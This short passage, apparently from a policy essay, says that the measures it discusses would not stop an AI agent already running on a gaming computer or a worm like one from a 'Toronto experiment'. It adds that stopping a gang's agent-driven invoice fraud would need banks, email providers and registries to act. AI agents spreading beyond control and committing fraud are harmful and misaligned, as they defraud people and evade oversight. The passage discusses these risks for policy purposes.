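None of these measures would stop an agent already running on a gaming computer, or a worm like the one in the Toronto experiment. To interrupt the invoice fraud at that stage, the government would have to work with the banks, email providers and registries that the gang's agents use.
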